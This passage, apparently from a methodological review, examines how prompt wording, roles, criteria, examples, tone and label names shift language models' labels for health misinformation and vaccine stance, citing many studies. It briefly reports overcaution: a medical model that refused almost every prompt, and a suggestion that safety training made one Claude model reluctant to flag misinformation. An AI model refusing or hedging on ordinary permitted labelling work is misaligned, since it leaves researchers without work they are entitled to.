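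Because each text had several answers, the researchers could compare whole distributions of labels using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. On average, people's labels diverged from those under the basic instruction by 0.32, and the models' labels by 0.22. But the human figure varied little with the instruction (standard deviation 0.03), while the models' figure varied much more (0.14).

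The higher human average probably reflects the small groups. Two sets of ten people will give somewhat different answers even with identical instructions, while the models gave 100 answers per text, which smooths out such differences. Li, Papay and Klinger acknowledge this. They did not give the basic instruction to a second group of annotators, so their study has no human equivalent of the 3% flip rate for repeated runs. The standard deviations are better evidence, and they suggest that the particular change of wording affected the models more than the people.

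Statistical tests found that people's labels differed from labels given under the basic instruction in 8 of 18 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. Four of the eight involved new labels, a new scale or added definitions, which arguably change the question. The other four changes were reversing the order of the labels, asking for a confidence score, misspelling the labels, and asking annotators to be careful. The tests may also overstate the number of differences, because they treat labels as independent although each annotator supplied 20.

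Of these, the request to be careful is the closest to a change of tone. It changed people's emotion labels but had no significant effect on their offensiveness ratings, and it affected people much more than it affected the models. Emotional remarks in general affected the models less than new labels or added definitions did. This evidence suggests that the tone of an instruction can change people's labels as well as models', though neither task involved judging whether a claim was true.

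Earlier researchers had given human annotators five versions of a similar task with the same tweets, so Reiter and colleagues could compare people and models in percentage points. The standard deviation of the share labelled offensive was 3.3 points across the human versions and 4.6 across six model versions. For hate speech, it was 2.7 and 5.1. The models' standard deviations were therefore 1.4 and 1.9 times the human ones, but these ratios are rough because people and models saw different versions. The results still suggest that shifts of a few points are ordinary for labels this subjective.

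For the 200 vaccine posts, a fair comparison with human coders would need three similar groups, two given the neutral instruction and one given the alarmed one. The difference between the two neutral groups would show how much people vary when the wording stays the same. If the alarmed group flagged about 12 points more than either neutral group, the model would have responded to the alarm much as people do, and the researcher would have good reason to add a rule about how strict to be.

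## How misinformation labels change with the instruction

In studies of real health texts, changing the instruction has often changed the labels by more than the 12 points in the invented vaccine example. But the researchers usually changed more than the tone. They gave the model a role, a list of criteria or worked examples, and any of these can change the question itself.

### Assigned roles

In July 2023, Haupt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge their 36 COVID-19 tweets, 12 of which contained misinformation, in different roles. The prompt told the model to suppose it was a person with a certain education, home area, political belief, religion and personality, for example a conservative, religious and empathetic graduate from a rural area. The researchers ran each of the 48 possible identities 30 times on each tweet, for 51,840 answers. They also ran prompts that gave only a political belief,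 liberal or conservative, and the plain prompt with no role.

The last two columns below follow from the published averages for each type of tweet. The coders' own share of misinformation was 33%.

| Role in the prompt | Misinformation tweets flagged | Other tweets flagged | Share of all answers that were "misinformation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 7.6% | 28% |
| Full identity | 29.3% | 5.7% | 14% |
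| Political belief only | 19.2% | 0.9% | 7% |

With a role in the prompt, the model flagged fewer tweets of almost every kind, so correct detections and false alarms both fell. In signal detection terms, a political belief mostly raised the threshold for flagging (c), from about 0.5 to 1.6, while the ability to tell misinformation from other tweets (d′) fell from 1.9 to 1.5. A full identity raised the threshold less but reduced d′ more, to about 1.0. These values are rough because they pool tweets of very different difficulty.

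The labels changed even on posts that were not borderline. Without a role, the model flagged "Btw hydroxychloroquine cures Covid." in 93% of runs (28 of 30). With a full identity it flagged the tweet 28% of the time, and with only a political belief it never did. The plain prompt usually caught nine misinformation tweets, and the full identities lowered the flagging rate for eight of them by 46 to 79 percentage points. The exception was a tweet about a whistleblower who supposedly had documents proving "THERE IS NO VIRUS", which the model flagged nearly every time.

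The role's political identity made little difference. Conservative identities caught 30.4% of the misinformation and liberal ones 28.1%. When the prompt gave only a political belief, the liberal role caught 22% and the conservative role 17%, but the whole difference came from one angry tweet about masks on children. On the other 11 tweets, each role flagged misinformation in 57 of 330 answers.

That is odd if the model was imitating such people, since American conservatives were more sceptical of COVID-19 guidance than liberals. Haupt and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether ChatGPT took on the views of its roles. The result is harder to interpret because the role prompt also included the instruction "be sure to align your reasoning with your identity description above", which the plain prompt did not. The role prompt therefore fails the same-question test, and 29.3% is arguably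 not a measure of accuracy. Separating the effect of the role from the effect of the instruction to follow it would require running the role prompts without that instruction.

The prompt's definition mentioned intent, which may also have affected the labels. In the published examples for the hydroxychloroquine tweet, the model answered "no" under both political roles and gave the lack of deliberate deception as a reason. Without a role, it called the claim false and didn't mention intent. The roles may have made the model apply a part of the definition that it otherwise ignored. Two examples can't establish that, and the model's explanations are unreliable evidence of what changed its answers. They mentioned the assigned politics in 61% of answers, although switching the role from one party's supporters to the other's changed detection by only about two points.

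### Experts' criteria

Adding a list of criteria to the prompt seems safer than adding a role, since the list tells the model what the experts looked for. Bolduc, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs serve in identifying fake Health Information*, tested this on 606 health news releases. Experts in medicine, journalism and public health had already rated each release on ten criteria, including the quality of the evidence, sensational language, cost, side effects and conflicts of interest. They had classed 315 releases as true and 291 as fake.

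The researchers gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro three prompts. The first only asked the model to look for misleading information in a release. The second had the model rate the release on the ten criteria, and a release that failed six or more counted as fake. The third added summaries, for five of the criteria, of why experts had failed releases. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two categories. The last column is calculated assuming that a model labelled as fake every true release it did not pass.

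| Prompt | Model | True releases passed | Fake releases caught | Macro-F1 | Apparent share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | GPT-4 | 90.6% | 11.2% | 0.45 | 10% |
| Short question | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 88.4% | 0.49 | 83% |
| Ten criteria | GPT-4 | 97.5% | 2.2% | 0.37 | 2% |
| Ten criteria | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.6% | 68.1% | 0.66 | 52% |
| Criteria and reasons | GPT-4 | 84.9% | 43.4% | 0.63 | 29% |
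| Criteria and reasons | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 93.7% | 0.96 | 46% |

With the short question, GPT-4 labelled about 10% of the releases fake and Gemini about 83%, compared with the experts' 48%. Each model gave most releases the same label, so neither was much good at telling fake releases from real ones. Their F1 scores were nearly the same, so comparing only F1 would have missed the difference between them.

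The criteria helped Gemini and hurt GPT-4, which then caught only 2% of the fakes. Bolduc and colleagues read the models' justifications to find out why. GPT-4 often passed a release because the release mentioned its limitations somewhere, and it accepted words like "breakthrough" inside quotations. The experts had objected in both cases. The model still has to judge how much is too much under a criterion such as "sensational language", and GPT-4 was lenient on nearly every criterion. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), which tested prompts for classifying social science texts, also found that adding relevant context did not steadily raise accuracy.

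The short question and the ten criteria also differ in meaning. A release can leave out a drug's price, side effects and alternatives without making a false statement. The experts' "fake" is therefore closer to "badly reported", and a prompt that asked only about misleading information didn't include that definition.

Adding the experts' reasons improved both models, but the high score of 0.96 needs to be repeated on new releases before anyone relies on it. The researchers took the reasons from the same collection they tested on, using 50 fake releases for each of the five criteria, so the model may have received a summary of what was wrong with many of the releases it then had to judge. They also settled on this kind of prompt after trying several.

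### Examples and step-by-step reasoning

Instead of describing the standard, a researcher can show it with a few labelled posts. *Beyond Binary Detection* tested this on 390 Reddit posts about cancer that clinicians had labelled. The instruction and definition stayed the same, and 21 models received between zero and five examples of each category. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was steady, with F1 always between 0.878 and 0.896. Some small models were not, as the share of harmless posts they wrongly flagged shows:

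| Model | No examples | One per category | Two per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 59% | 28% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 36% | 53% |

Adding examples to the prompt halved the false alarms of one small OpenAI model but doubled those of another, so a researcher can't assume that a change that helps one model will help another.

The larger models' steadiness is encouraging, but two features of the study made it more likely. The prompt told the model to answer "No" if there was insufficient information, a rule that leaves less to infer from the wording. The researchers also drew the posts from those on which four models already agreed, so probably few were borderline. They acknowledge this.

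The more detailed labels depended far more on examples. When GPT-4o classified the type of misinformation in a post, such as fabricated content or a false context, its F1 was 0.12 without examples and 0.71 with four per category. The two clinicians also had trouble agreeing on this label, with a kappa of 0.30, compared with 0.85 for whether a post contained any misinformation.

Another common addition is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a bare instruction and with worked examples. The study used social media posts on mixed topics, some about health, that fact-checkers had already assessed. It included four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 and a panel of 18 people, chosen from 25 recruits partly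 for how well they had spotted misinformation.

GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the four models, classified 40 of the 61 posts correctly (65.6%) with a bare instruction, 42 (68.9%) with examples and 44 (72.1%) with chain-of-thought. The panel scored 70.1%. The abstract gives 67.2% for chain-of-thought and puts the panel ahead, which does not match the detailed results. Wojtczak and colleagues report that chain-of-thought was significantly better than the bare instruction. With a net gain of four posts, McNemar's statistic can exceed 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, only if no other post changed between right and wrong.

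A bigger problem is that the study can't show that any of the three prompts made the model better at recognising misinformation. Although the paper describes its sample as 88% misinformation, the published scores imply 44 false posts and 17 true ones. A model that answered "misinformation" every time would have been right about 44 of the 61 posts, or 72.1%. The best prompt was no more accurate than that, and the human panel was slightly less accurate.

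Its case studies are more informative. One post promoted raw vegetable juice as a cure for serious illness. The human annotators mostly flagged it because readers might put off seeing a doctor, while the models took it for a personal story. The models also treated a doubtful claim about pregnancy as an expression of surprise. As with the earlier flu-shot post, the label in both cases depends on whether an implied claim counts. A definition that settles this would probably help more with such posts than an instruction to think step by step.

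### Reworded instructions and added claims

Unlike these experiments, *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation in general, changes only the wording of the instruction in one of its tests. That test reworded the policy the model had to apply and kept the answers in the same order. Another test kept the policy and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag".

Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in one test set under the original prompt, 49% under the reworded one and 33% with the letters exchanged. It missed at most 3% of the items it should have flagged in all three cases, so the two changes reduced false alarms with little or no increase in misses. The rewording had little effect on Qwen2.5 7B, whose false alarms went from 21% to 24%. It also had little effect on Gemma 2 9B, but on another test set, exchanging the letters cut that model's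 false alarms from 26% to 4% and raised its misses from 6% to 46%, even though the letters have no bearing on whether a post breaks a rule. These are small models from 2024, however, and the items were not health posts.

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, did use health material. They tested four small models, GPT-4.1-nano and three with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 items from each of three datasets. Two contain medical questions. The third contains tweets for the model to label as for, against or neutral towards COVID-19 vaccines, so it tests stance rather than misinformation.

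They changed each prompt in two ways. One version replaced medical terms with everyday words. The other put a false health claim in front of the prompt, with a warning that the evidence did not support it. Averaged over all three datasets, everyday words lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and the false claims lowered it by 7.2. For the vaccine tweets, the percentages of correct labels were:

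| Model | Original prompt | Everyday words | False claim added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 72 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 67 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 73 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 74 | 75 | 63 |

One tweet called some vaccine news "so much better than expected". All four models labelled it favourable, but none did when the prompt opened with a claim that natural immunity is always better than immunity from a vaccine. The researchers supplied that claim, and it had no bearing on what the tweet's author thought, so the models seem to have based their labels partly on the prompt instead of the tweet.

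Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals with and without the false claims don't overlap, but their results show this only for Mistral. With the false claims, Llama classified three fewer tweets correctly. The study also had no control with a true or irrelevant sentence of the same length first, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from the distraction of extra text rather than the false content.

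Some evidence suggests that adding text to a prompt can reduce accuracy even when the text is true. *Good evidence confuses ChatGPT when used for health information* (2024), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a test of 100 questions about whether a treatment works. According to Cosmos' *Asking ChatGPT a health-related question?*, accuracy fell to 63% when the prompt included evidence, and to 28% when the model could also answer "unsure". Bevan Koopman, one of the researchers, said accuracy fell whether or not the evidence was correct, and suggested that the evidence added noise. The 28% is less alarming if every question has a yes-or-no answer, because "unsure" then always counts as wrong. Allowing that answer will lower the score of any model that uses it, even where admitting doubt would be sensible.

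### Tone on its own

A search of arXiv and PubMed Central in late 2026 found no study that changed only the tone of the instruction for labelling health content. Existing experiments on tone test how well models answer questions when the user is polite or rude.

The most detailed is *Mind Your Tone* from 2026. Besides its five levels of politeness, it included gushing flattery ("you are never wrong") and threats ("If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you"). Four models answered 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of 57 subjects, in each of the seven tones. The researchers repeated everything ten times and averaged the results:

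| Model | Best tone | Worst tone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral, 81.3% | Threatening, 79.3% | 2.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | Neutral, 82.4% | Threatening, 71.2% | 11.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening, 90.7% | Neutral, 89.4% | 1.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite, 73.0% | Flattering, 60.5% | 12.5 points |

No advice about tone would suit all four models. Threats gave the best result for one Gemini model and the worst for both OpenAI models, while a neutral tone gave the worst result for that Gemini model and the best for both OpenAI models. The two models with large differences between tones are the cheapest and smallest in their families, and most of their losses came from flattery and threats that no researcher would put in a labelling prompt. Between polite, neutral and merely rude wording, neither model's results varied by more than about 3 points.

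The small differences also warrant some caution. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the statistical tests treat the ten runs as the sample, so they show that the 1.3-point difference, about seven of the 570 questions, would probably appear again if the same questions were repeated. They don't show that it would appear with other questions or a differently worded threat.

In 2025 the same two researchers published an earlier short paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, in which GPT-4o scored 84.8% on 50 questions when they were worded very rudely and 80.8% when they were worded very politely, a difference of two questions. When the researchers reran those 50 questions in February 2026, the gap shrank to 0.4 points (82.6% and 82.2%).

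Other experiments also found modest effects that depend on the model. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, the few significant differences were all in humanities subjects, mainly philosophy and professional law, and they shrank when the researchers pooled the subjects. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. Politeness raised average quality by up to 11%, but the effect varied with the language, the model and how polite the earlier conversation had been. Llama 3 was the most sensitive of the five.

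These results concern answer quality, which can stay the same while the threshold for applying a label changes. Multiple-choice questions cannot reveal such a change, because a greater tendency to label claims as misinformation would not favour A, B, C or D. The closest task to labelling in this line of research is bias detection, which Yin and colleagues tested in 2024. According to *Mind Your Tone*, they found that models often did worse on this task and on summarising when prompts were impolite, and that extreme politeness did not reliably help.

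## How stance labels change with prompts and label names

Labelling stance can be difficult even though, unlike spotting misinformation, it doesn't require deciding whether a post is true. Many writers never state their position, so a model has to infer it, and a small change in the prompt can change what it infers from the same words.

### What the writer leaves unsaid

Some posts express opposite views of two targets. Annan and colleagues invented examples resembling the posts their models misclassified. In one, the writer trusts the measles vaccine but calls the COVID-19 vaccine ineffective. The target was the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, so the correct label was "positive", but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered "negative". If the target had been just "vaccines", neither label would clearly have been wrong.

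Sarcasm reverses the literal meaning of a text. Another invented writer tells people to skip their vaccines and rely on herd immunity, because "a few thousand dead kids is just the cost of freedom". The writer is mocking opponents of vaccination, so the stance towards vaccination is favourable. GPT-4 classified the stance correctly, but GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet answered "negative". All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better on sarcasm this obvious.

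*SICI* (2026), an index of how hard a text is to label for stance, combines seven factors. They include whether the text mentions the target, how much the reader has to infer or already know, and how far the text's sentiment differs from its stance. Models also made mistakes on the simplest texts, where they tended to assign a stance when there was none, most often "against". Llama 3.3 showed a similar tendency in the Gyawali study of vaccine posts.

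"Neutral" is a difficult category for people too. Annan and colleagues used it for posts with no clear sentiment, mixed sentiment, or no explicit argument for or against vaccination. The herd immunity post doesn't explicitly argue for vaccination, so a coder who took that definition literally could call it neutral. GPT-4 answered "neutral" for another sarcastic example, and the researchers counted this as an error.

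In *Use of large language models as a scalable approach*, Espinosa and Salathé (2024) and two colleagues each labelled the same 1,000 vaccine tweets as positive, neutral or negative. Espinosa and Salathé are both public health experts, but one labelled 87% of the tweets neutral and the other 46%. The two colleagues, an experienced annotator and an administrator, labelled 80% and 36% neutral. The experts' 41-percentage-point gap is far larger than the 12-point shift in the invented vaccine example. If two prompts produced a gap this large, a researcher might blame the model, when the problem could be that nobody had defined "neutral".

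### Label names without definitions

A model given only the name of a category has to infer what the category includes. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of names matters, using 900 Reddit comments about three claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false. The health claim was that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach to cure COVID-19. Trump had speculated in April 2020 about using disinfectant inside the body, but did not tell people to do it. The other two claims were that a billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California and that a man's tattoos proved he belonged to the gang MS-13.

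Each comment belonged to one of three categories: "belief" if it supported or spread the claim, "fact-check" if it corrected the claim, and "other". The models received either general or topic-specific names for these categories. The general names were "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". Each topic-specific set had six names, which the researchers later merged into the three categories. For the bleach claim, the names were "disbelief", "insistence", "clarification", "scepticism", "meta" and "off-topic".

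The table gives macro-F1 over the three categories. Random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Model | Water claim, general names | Water claim, specific names | Bleach claim, general names | Bleach claim, specific names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
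| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Specific label names helped five of the seven models on the water claim. On the bleach claim, they helped two, BART-MNLI and Sonnet, and neither gain was statistically significant. Four models did worse on the bleach claim, but the study did not test whether those drops were significant.

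Lee and colleagues highlight BART-MNLI's rise from 0.31 to 0.54, but that model doesn't follow instructions. It estimates how well a comment supports the sentence "This text is about", completed with each label name. "This text is about outrage" makes sense, but "This text is about spreads misinformation" is ungrammatical, so the general names may have suited this model badly. Sonnet's rise from 0.38 to 0.65 is better evidence that label names affect a model that follows instructions.

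Lee and colleagues suggest that specific names added little on the health topic because the general names already described the discussion adequately, but this is hard to accept when the general names produced scores between 0.28 and 0.53. Another possible explanation lies in how the annotators defined the labels. For the water claim, "belief" covered comments expressing outrage at billionaires, and one of the specific names was "outrage". For the bleach claim, "belief" covered anger, ridicule and political humour, so a person joking about Trump and bleach could count as a believer. A model could not infer from the word "insistence" that it should include jokes. "Disbelief" is also ambiguous, since it could mean doubt about the claim or astonishment at Trump.

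The published prompt contained only a short instruction, the label names and the comment, without the claim, the annotators' definitions or the rest of the discussion. A model given a joke about bleach therefore had to guess that the joke referred to a particular false claim, and that repeating the claim in a joke counted as spreading it.

This also makes the most surprising result harder to interpret. With the general names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42 across all three topics, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50. Sonnet's F1 for "belief" was only 0.17. Lee and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which they think made Sonnet less likely to say that a comment "spreads misinformation". They also point to its refusals, but these can't explain much of the gap, because Sonnet refused only 5 of the 900 comments and an older Sonnet model labelled those instead.

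With the specific names, Sonnet's F1 for "belief" ranged from 0.46 to 0.72 across the three topics, and its macro-F1 was the highest of the seven models on each. Reluctance to accuse someone of spreading misinformation would explain that recovery, but so would a better understanding of what the annotators meant. A better test would keep the three categories and their definitions the same, and change only "spreads misinformation" to something like "repeats the claim".

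The human labels have weaknesses too. GPT-4o suggested comments for each category, and one annotator accepted or rejected them until there were 100 per category for each topic. Two annotators agreed on 83% of the final labels (kappa 0.75), and most of their disagreements involved "other". To check whether GPT-4o had picked unusually easy comments, Lee and colleagues compared them with a random sample and found that BART-MNLI was only slightly more confident about the selected ones. That comparison can't test whether GPT-4o's suggestions influenced the annotator. The sample also can't be used to estimate how many Reddit users believed the claims, because the researchers made the categories equal in size.

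### Requests for an explanation or a score

Asking a model to explain its labels, even if only to make them easier to check, may change the labels. In a study by Espinosa and Salathé, this request seems to have changed GPT-3.5's most common label. They ran eight prompts with each of six models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The first prompt was a short question without examples, and the second differed mainly in requesting an explanation. GPT-3.5's most common label was "positive" with the first prompt and "negative" with the second. It was "neutral" with the other six prompts, which included examples.

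Llama 3 8B was even less consistent. Its most common label was "positive" with the fifth prompt and "negative" with the sixth. According to the published list of features, the prompts differed only in that the fifth described three general situations that count as positive and the sixth described two. The models ran at a temperature of 0.8, so some labels would have changed even with the same prompt, but random changes are unlikely to reverse the most common label across hundreds of tweets.

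At least three of the four human coders agreed on 756 of the tweets, and 74% of those were neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would have been right 74% of the time. GPT-4 beat this with seven of its eight prompts, while the other five models never did. GPT-4 also gave similar shares of each label whichever prompt it received, and so did Mixtral once the prompt included examples. The shares therefore changed most with the prompt in the weaker models, all of which are now old.

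The coders split two against two on another 214 tweets. The researchers chose one of their two labels at random as the correct answer, so even a model that always picked one of those labels would be right about half the time. Accuracy on these tweets ranged from 22% to 52%, depending on the model and prompt.

Only one of the four tasks that Atreja and colleagues tested concerns stance. The models had to decide whether a reply to a rumour supported it, denied it, questioned it or merely commented on it, and the rumours were not specifically about health. The table gives the share of usable answers that were correct, averaged over the other features of the prompts:

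| Change to the prompt | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores instead of a label | 70% to 53% | 67% to 53% |
| Explanation requested | 60% to 64% | 63% to 60% |
| Definitions added | 62% to 62% | 62% to 61% |
| Instruction shortened | 63% to 60% | 62% to 61% |

Asking for scores hurt both models' performance, while asking for an explanation helped one and hurt the other. Definitions made almost no difference here, although they raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 15 percentage points when it classified news headlines. Even the best average is poor, because 84% of the replies were comments and a model that always answered "comment" would have scored higher.

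ChatGPT's "neutral" labels rose from 20% to 54% when it was asked for an explanation, but it was rating the sentiment of film reviews, not stance. The rise shows how much a middle category can grow. The GPT-3.5 result on vaccine tweets is closer to the problem a health researcher faces.

### More detail and more examples

In *When More Shots Don’t Help*, Sun, Pendyala and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model more information helps, using tweets from 2023 about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cervical cancer. They compared a basic prompt with a detailed one and added between 0 and 30 labelled examples, chosen either at random or in equal numbers from "in favor", "against" and "neutral or unclear". They tested the resulting 42 prompt designs on seven models.

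Sun, Pendyala and colleagues' *Optimizing Social Media Annotation of HPV Vaccine Skepticism and Misinformation* (2024), an earlier version of the study, lists the macro-F1 for every design. The last two columns give each model's lowest and highest scores. Flan-UL2 has scores for fewer designs because it could not process the longest prompts.

| Model | Basic prompt, no examples | Detailed prompt, no examples | Lowest | Highest |
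|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the best score, but a poorly chosen design lowered it by up to 0.11. It did best with three or six examples, split equally among the three labels, and worst with the basic prompt and 24 random examples. Without examples, the detailed prompt improved Mistral 7B's results and worsened Mixtral's, although the same company made both models.

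How the examples are chosen probably matters because only about 8% of the tweets available as examples were neutral. Three random examples would include no neutral tweet about 77% of the time, while choosing equally from the three labels guarantees one. The rarity of neutral tweets also makes the scores less precise. The test set contained only about 31 of them, yet their F1 score makes up a third of the macro-F1. A few changed labels can therefore move the macro-F1 by a couple of hundredths, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table mean little.

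The detailed prompt told the model to act as an expert content analyst, defined the labels more fully, listed the kinds of statement to consider, and warned that mistakes "may have costly consequences". The warning is close to an alarmed tone, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't separate its effect from those of the other three changes.

The new definitions also changed the question, because the detailed prompt defined "against" as including "skeptical or inaccurate statements" that oppose vaccination, question its benefits or link it to harm. A parent who asks whether a reported link to infertility is true might be sceptical without opposing the vaccine. The basic prompt left the model to judge that from the whole tweet, while the detailed one pushed it towards "against". A difference between the two labels would not necessarily be an error.

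*Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) reports that adding background information about the target also made stance labels less accurate, including on tweets about COVID-19. This may be because models confuse the attitude of the added text with that of the tweet's author, as they seemed to do when Zhao and Yang put a false health claim in front of the prompt.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues named the subject of the tweets in the prompt, such as cancer or reproductive health. Without examples in the prompt, Mixtral's F1 rose from 0.83 to between 0.98 and 1.00. The comparison used different sets of tweets and left out the neutral ones, so the prompt change may explain only part of the increase.

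Even the main results probably understate how much labels would change in ordinary use. Three coders had labelled 1,050 tweets, and Sun and colleagues removed the 28% on which the coders disagreed. This gave them more trustworthy labels to test against but also removed many borderline tweets. Barrie and colleagues found low stability scores for political stance in a test that did not filter tweets this way.

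### Training a model on the labels

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on labelled items so that it learns the categories from them instead of from a prompt. Lee and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019. It scored 0.62, while Haiku, the best prompted model with the general names, scored 0.50. For "belief", RoBERTa's F1 was 0.52 and Haiku's was 0.34. The gap was smaller with the specific names, with which Sonnet averaged 0.57 over the three topics. However, the researchers had derived those names from the same comments they used for testing, which may have raised Sonnet's score.

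Sun and colleagues found the opposite. Prompted models usually did better than their three fine-tuned models, which scored between 0.77 and 0.81. The two results are compatible, because the prompts in the HPV study included written criteria for each label and usually examples too, whereas those in the Reddit study gave only the label names. RoBERTa had learned from about 240 labelled comments per topic, so it could pick up the annotators' habit of counting ridicule as belief. Much of its advantage may therefore come from information the researchers could have put in the prompt. Lee and colleagues did not test prompts with examples, so their study can't show how much of the gap a better prompt would close.

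## When the claim comes in confident, authoritative or leading language

Wording can affect the labels even when the labelling prompt is fixed, because each item comes in its writer's own words. One person posts that flu shots give you the flu, another has heard that they might, and a third adds that a doctor confirmed it. If a model accepts confident claims more readily, it will miss more false claims when they are stated confidently.

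Most of the evidence comes from research on chatbots, where the user believes or passes on the false claim. In labelling, the researcher instead shows the model a stranger's post and asks for a judgement, so some of these findings apply to labelling better than others.

### False claims in hospital notes and Reddit posts

The largest experiment did ask for a judgement. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, gave 20 models health texts that each contained a false claim and asked whether anything in them was incorrect. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on the website HealthManagement, describes three collections of texts:

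- real hospital discharge notes, to each of which two physicians had added one invented recommendation;
- 140 posts repeating health myths, which physicians had picked from more than 760 on two public forums;
- invented clinical cases that two physicians had checked.

The models received each text with a neutral prompt and with ten others, each built around a logical fallacy such as an appeal to authority, for a total of over 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, gives smaller totals of nine models and more than a million prompts.

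With the neutral prompt, the models accepted the false claim about 32% of the time, a sensitivity of 68%. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives acceptance rates of 46.1% for text from the discharge notes and 8.9% for text from the Reddit posts. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded in Mount Sinai's announcement that a claim's wording affects these models more than its accuracy does.

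The gap between notes and posts doesn't prove that, because the two collections contained different claims. The Reddit posts repeated familiar myths, including some about rectal garlic and mammograms, and the models' training data probably included rebuttals of them. Physicians made up the false recommendations in the discharge notes, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, so rebuttals were less likely to exist. A false line in a discharge note is also surrounded by many genuine ones, while a post may contain little besides the myth.

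An older experiment suggests that whether models agree with a false claim depends a good deal on how familiar the claim is. Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, found that four models agreed with 23% to 32% of existing false health claims but 49% to 55% of false claims the researchers had invented, such as the claim that a liquid-only diet helps with depression. They put both kinds of claim into the same sort of question, so clinical language can't explain the difference.

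The 9% for Reddit comes from different false claims than those in the discharge notes, although the medical blog Science-Based Medicine describes it as the result for "the same false claims" in casual language. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have had to put the cold-milk advice in a Reddit post and the garlic advice in a discharge note.

### A senior doctor's endorsement

The ten fallacy prompts allow a better comparison because the health text stayed the same. When the prompt mentioned a senior clinician's endorsement, acceptance rose from 32% to 35%. A "slippery slope" warning that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences raised it to 34%. Most of the other prompts lowered it. Adding that many people support the statement cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, to about one in eight.

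Science-Based Medicine suggests that models have learned to associate phrases like "everyone knows" with faulty reasoning. That is plausible, but the question also changed. In the neutral prompt, the model had to indicate whether the recommendation "contains any medically incorrect information". The published example of an authority prompt ended "Do you consider this statement medically correct?" A model that accepts a false claim would answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. A model that tends to answer "no" would therefore accept fewer false claims under the second wording, even if the prompt contained no fallacy.

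If all ten fallacy prompts ended the same way, comparing them with each other is safer than comparing them with the neutral prompt. The appeal to authority then looks much more harmful than the appeal to popularity, with 35% acceptance against about 12%. The models answered in a structured form, which may have reduced the problem.

University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* notes that every text contained fabricated information. The results therefore measure sensitivity but not specificity, and a model that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. One medical model, MediPhi, reached 0% acceptance, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. Without accurate texts for comparison, we can't tell whether the endorsement made the models worse at recognising false advice or more willing to accept advice of any kind. Some increase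 in willingness would be reasonable, since an experienced doctor's approval is normally evidence for a treatment.

The endorsement raised acceptance for the discharge notes and the invented cases but made no material difference for the social media posts, which most resemble the texts that misinformation researchers label.

### Assertive and hedged opinions

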